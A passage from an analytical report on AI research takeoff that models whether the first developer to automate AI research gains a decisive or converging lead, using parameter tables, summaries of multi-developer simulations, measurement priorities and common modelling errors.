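| r is 1.9 | Tenfold after 17 months | Decisive |
| r is 1.2, or λ is 0.25 | 1.3-fold at the ceiling | Converging |
| λ is 1 | Tenfold after 12 months | Decisive |
| No copying | Tenfold after 19 months | Decisive |
| Copying halves the gap every six months | 1.5-fold at the ceiling | Converging |
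| Ceiling is 16 orders of magnitude up | Tenfold after 24 months | Decisive |
| Leader's efficiency first doubles in one month | Tenfold after 7 months | Decisive |
| Follower starts two doublings behind | Tenfold after 23 months | Decisive |
| Follower has twice the compute | Follower draws level after 6 months | Reversed |
| Experiments have two thirds of the weight | Almost disappears | Converging |

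The base case is close to the boundary in both directions, so a more extreme case would be less fragile than the table suggests. With r at 1.9 and λ at 1, the lead reaches tenfold after eight months despite copying. With r at 1.07, the lead shrinks to 1.2 or less by the time the leader reaches the ceiling, even though r is above 1.

All the decisive outcomes are temporary if both developers face the same ceiling, so the leader would have to use its advantage within months.

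### The size of the head start

The initial lead matters most when acceleration is mild. The next table shows how much the follower must grow before the lead reaches tenfold, again assuming no copying and no ceiling.

| Starting lead | r = 1.9, λ = 1 | r = 1.9, λ = 0.5 | r = 1.2, λ = 1 | r = 1.2, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 310-fold | 240,000-fold | 68 million-fold | 13 quadrillion-fold |
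| 1.41 (half a doubling) | 23-fold | 1,200-fold | 34,000-fold | 2.8 billion-fold |
| 2 (one doubling) | 6.2-fold | 75-fold | 620-fold | 820,000-fold |
| 4 (two doublings) | 2.0-fold | 5.6-fold | 14-fold | 280-fold |

In the last column, a second doubling of head start reduces the growth required from 820,000-fold to 280-fold. Raising r from 1.2 to about 1.6 would have the same effect. A forecast that gives r to two decimal places but describes one company only as "ahead" therefore omits an input of similar importance.

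The leading American companies differ by a factor of about 1.5 in effective compute. This measure includes training compute, so the gap in software alone could be smaller or larger. Still, the figure suggests they are too close for mild acceleration to separate them, unless the first to automate its research gains a large head start from the resulting jump in speed.

### Simulations with several developers

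Few published simulations of an AI takeoff include more than one developer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. The leader takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower improves through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

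If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. It closes the gap quickly at first, but there is less to copy as it gets closer, and eventually it must rely on its own slower research. In a simpler version where the follower's own research has constant speed, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u) / s

where s is the share of the gap that copying closes per month and u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. A u of 3.9 and an s of 13% give 12 months.

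In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead if it spends at least 0.86% of its compute on capability research. At full speed it spends 50%, and the follower's own research is then only 13% as fast as the leader's at the same date and level of capability. If the leader spends only 0.5% on capability research and 25% on safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

This result depends heavily on the assumed inputs. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the copying rate to fit them. In the simpler version, copying accounts for 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. If the follower is six months behind but has the leader's compute and copies nothing, it catches a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12.

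The simulation also shows that a lead measured in time can shrink while the capability gap stays constant. Before any pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. If both developers pause capability research while their compute keeps growing, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months after a one-year pause and in 5.7 months after a two-year pause. Gan finds that halving the copying rate before any pause would add 2.9 months to the original 12, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would add 1.3 months.

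If Gan's capability index works like a logarithm of efficiency, closing 10.6% of the gap a month means a half-life of 6.5 months, so copying would be nearly twice as fast as in the base case above. At that rate, even with r at 1.9 and λ at 1, a twofold lead would shrink at first unless the leader's efficiency doubled in less than 2.6 months.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) simulates three developers under different arrangements. The model uses the ratio of how strongly better AI speeds up research to how quickly research gets harder. This ratio equals r when AI does all the research in Jones's equation. The model also includes a delay before an improvement helps further research, and a limit on how far the technology can advance.

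In Burtsev's model runs, the capabilities of three closed laboratories that share little diverge gradually. When the three share a lot, progress can reinforce itself across the group even though no member could sustain it alone. The sharing group put in 20% less effort than the closed laboratories but reached an illustrative threshold for human-level AI after 9.8 years rather than 10.4. It then took 2.8 years to reach the threshold for superintelligence, compared with 6.1 for the closed laboratories. A leader that keeps its discoveries secret could therefore widen its lead over its immediate rivals while progressing more slowly than a group that shares. Burtsev chose all the parameters to illustrate mechanisms, so the dates are not forecasts.

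The delay also limits how quickly a lead can widen. Burtsev shows that if an improvement takes time τ to feed back into research, a small difference cannot grow faster than

ln(r) / τ

however fast research becomes. Applied to the logarithmic gap between two isolated developers, a half-year delay means that going from twofold to tenfold takes at least about 11 months if r is 1.9, and more than three years if r is 1.2. Several of the times in the first table would then be too short.

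The best-known takeoff model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), follows a single leading project rather than a contest between projects. It focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In 38% of simulations, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. With median parameters, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If two equally equipped projects followed the median path and only taste improved, the ratio between their research speeds would shrink.

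The full model adds growing compute, so progress can accelerate even when taste alone would not accelerate it. Acceleration from inputs that both rivals receive need not widen a lead, as shown earlier. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, did not expect any company to be as far ahead as the fictional leader in *AI 2027*.

### What to measure

The most valuable thing to measure would be how much research can progress without more compute for experiments, because a severe compute bottleneck reverses the result even when r is high. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much the researchers improve algorithms. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies have enough compute to test this at the largest scale.

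The next priority is to estimate r itself. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI research accelerates. Knowing how fast research input grows would remove another 11% of the uncertainty, and knowing any other single parameter would remove at most 2%. This ranking applies to uncertainty about acceleration, not about leads, and the model leaves out experiments.

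λ is probably the third most important parameter for leads. In the base case, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 makes the outcome decisive, and halving it to 0.25 makes the lead converge. Automation should make λ easier to measure. Nobody can repeat a historical period with ten times as many human researchers, but a developer could give the same research problem to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of an AI system and compare the results.

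The rate of copying matters about as much as λ, but is harder for outsiders to measure because the relevant gap is between unreleased models. Developers could record how long rivals take to reproduce a method they have kept secret. The height of the ceiling matters mainly in intermediate cases, and may be impossible to measure before anyone approaches it. The ratio of the two developers' compute can matter more than any of these, but outsiders can already estimate it much better.

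Kokotajlo would also like regular studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. These would show whether automation is accelerating, but not whether one developer's lead over another is growing.

### Common errors

An r above 1 means that growth would accelerate under full automation, provided that experiments do not become a bottleneck. The most common mistake is to treat it as proof that the first developer to automate its research wins. With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.5, copying reduces a lead from a factor of 2 to 1.3 while the leader improves a millionfold. A rival with twice the compute overtakes the leader within months.

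A lead can still be harmful when r is below 1, because a developer that has more compute or automates first can pull ahead, at least for a while.

Notation causes another error. Some authors use r for the exponent 1+ε, so a reader who mistakes returns of 1.9 for that exponent would set ε at 0.9. A twofold lead would then seem to become tenfold by the time the follower had doubled its efficiency. The follower's efficiency would actually have to grow sixfold if λ is 1 and 75-fold if λ is 0.5.

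The date when the formula reaches infinity is also the wrong date to use for when the leader wins. In the base case without copying, the formula reaches infinity in 26 months. The lead passes tenfold seven months before that, and the leader reaches a ceiling six orders of magnitude up about three months before it. By month 26, the follower has almost caught up.
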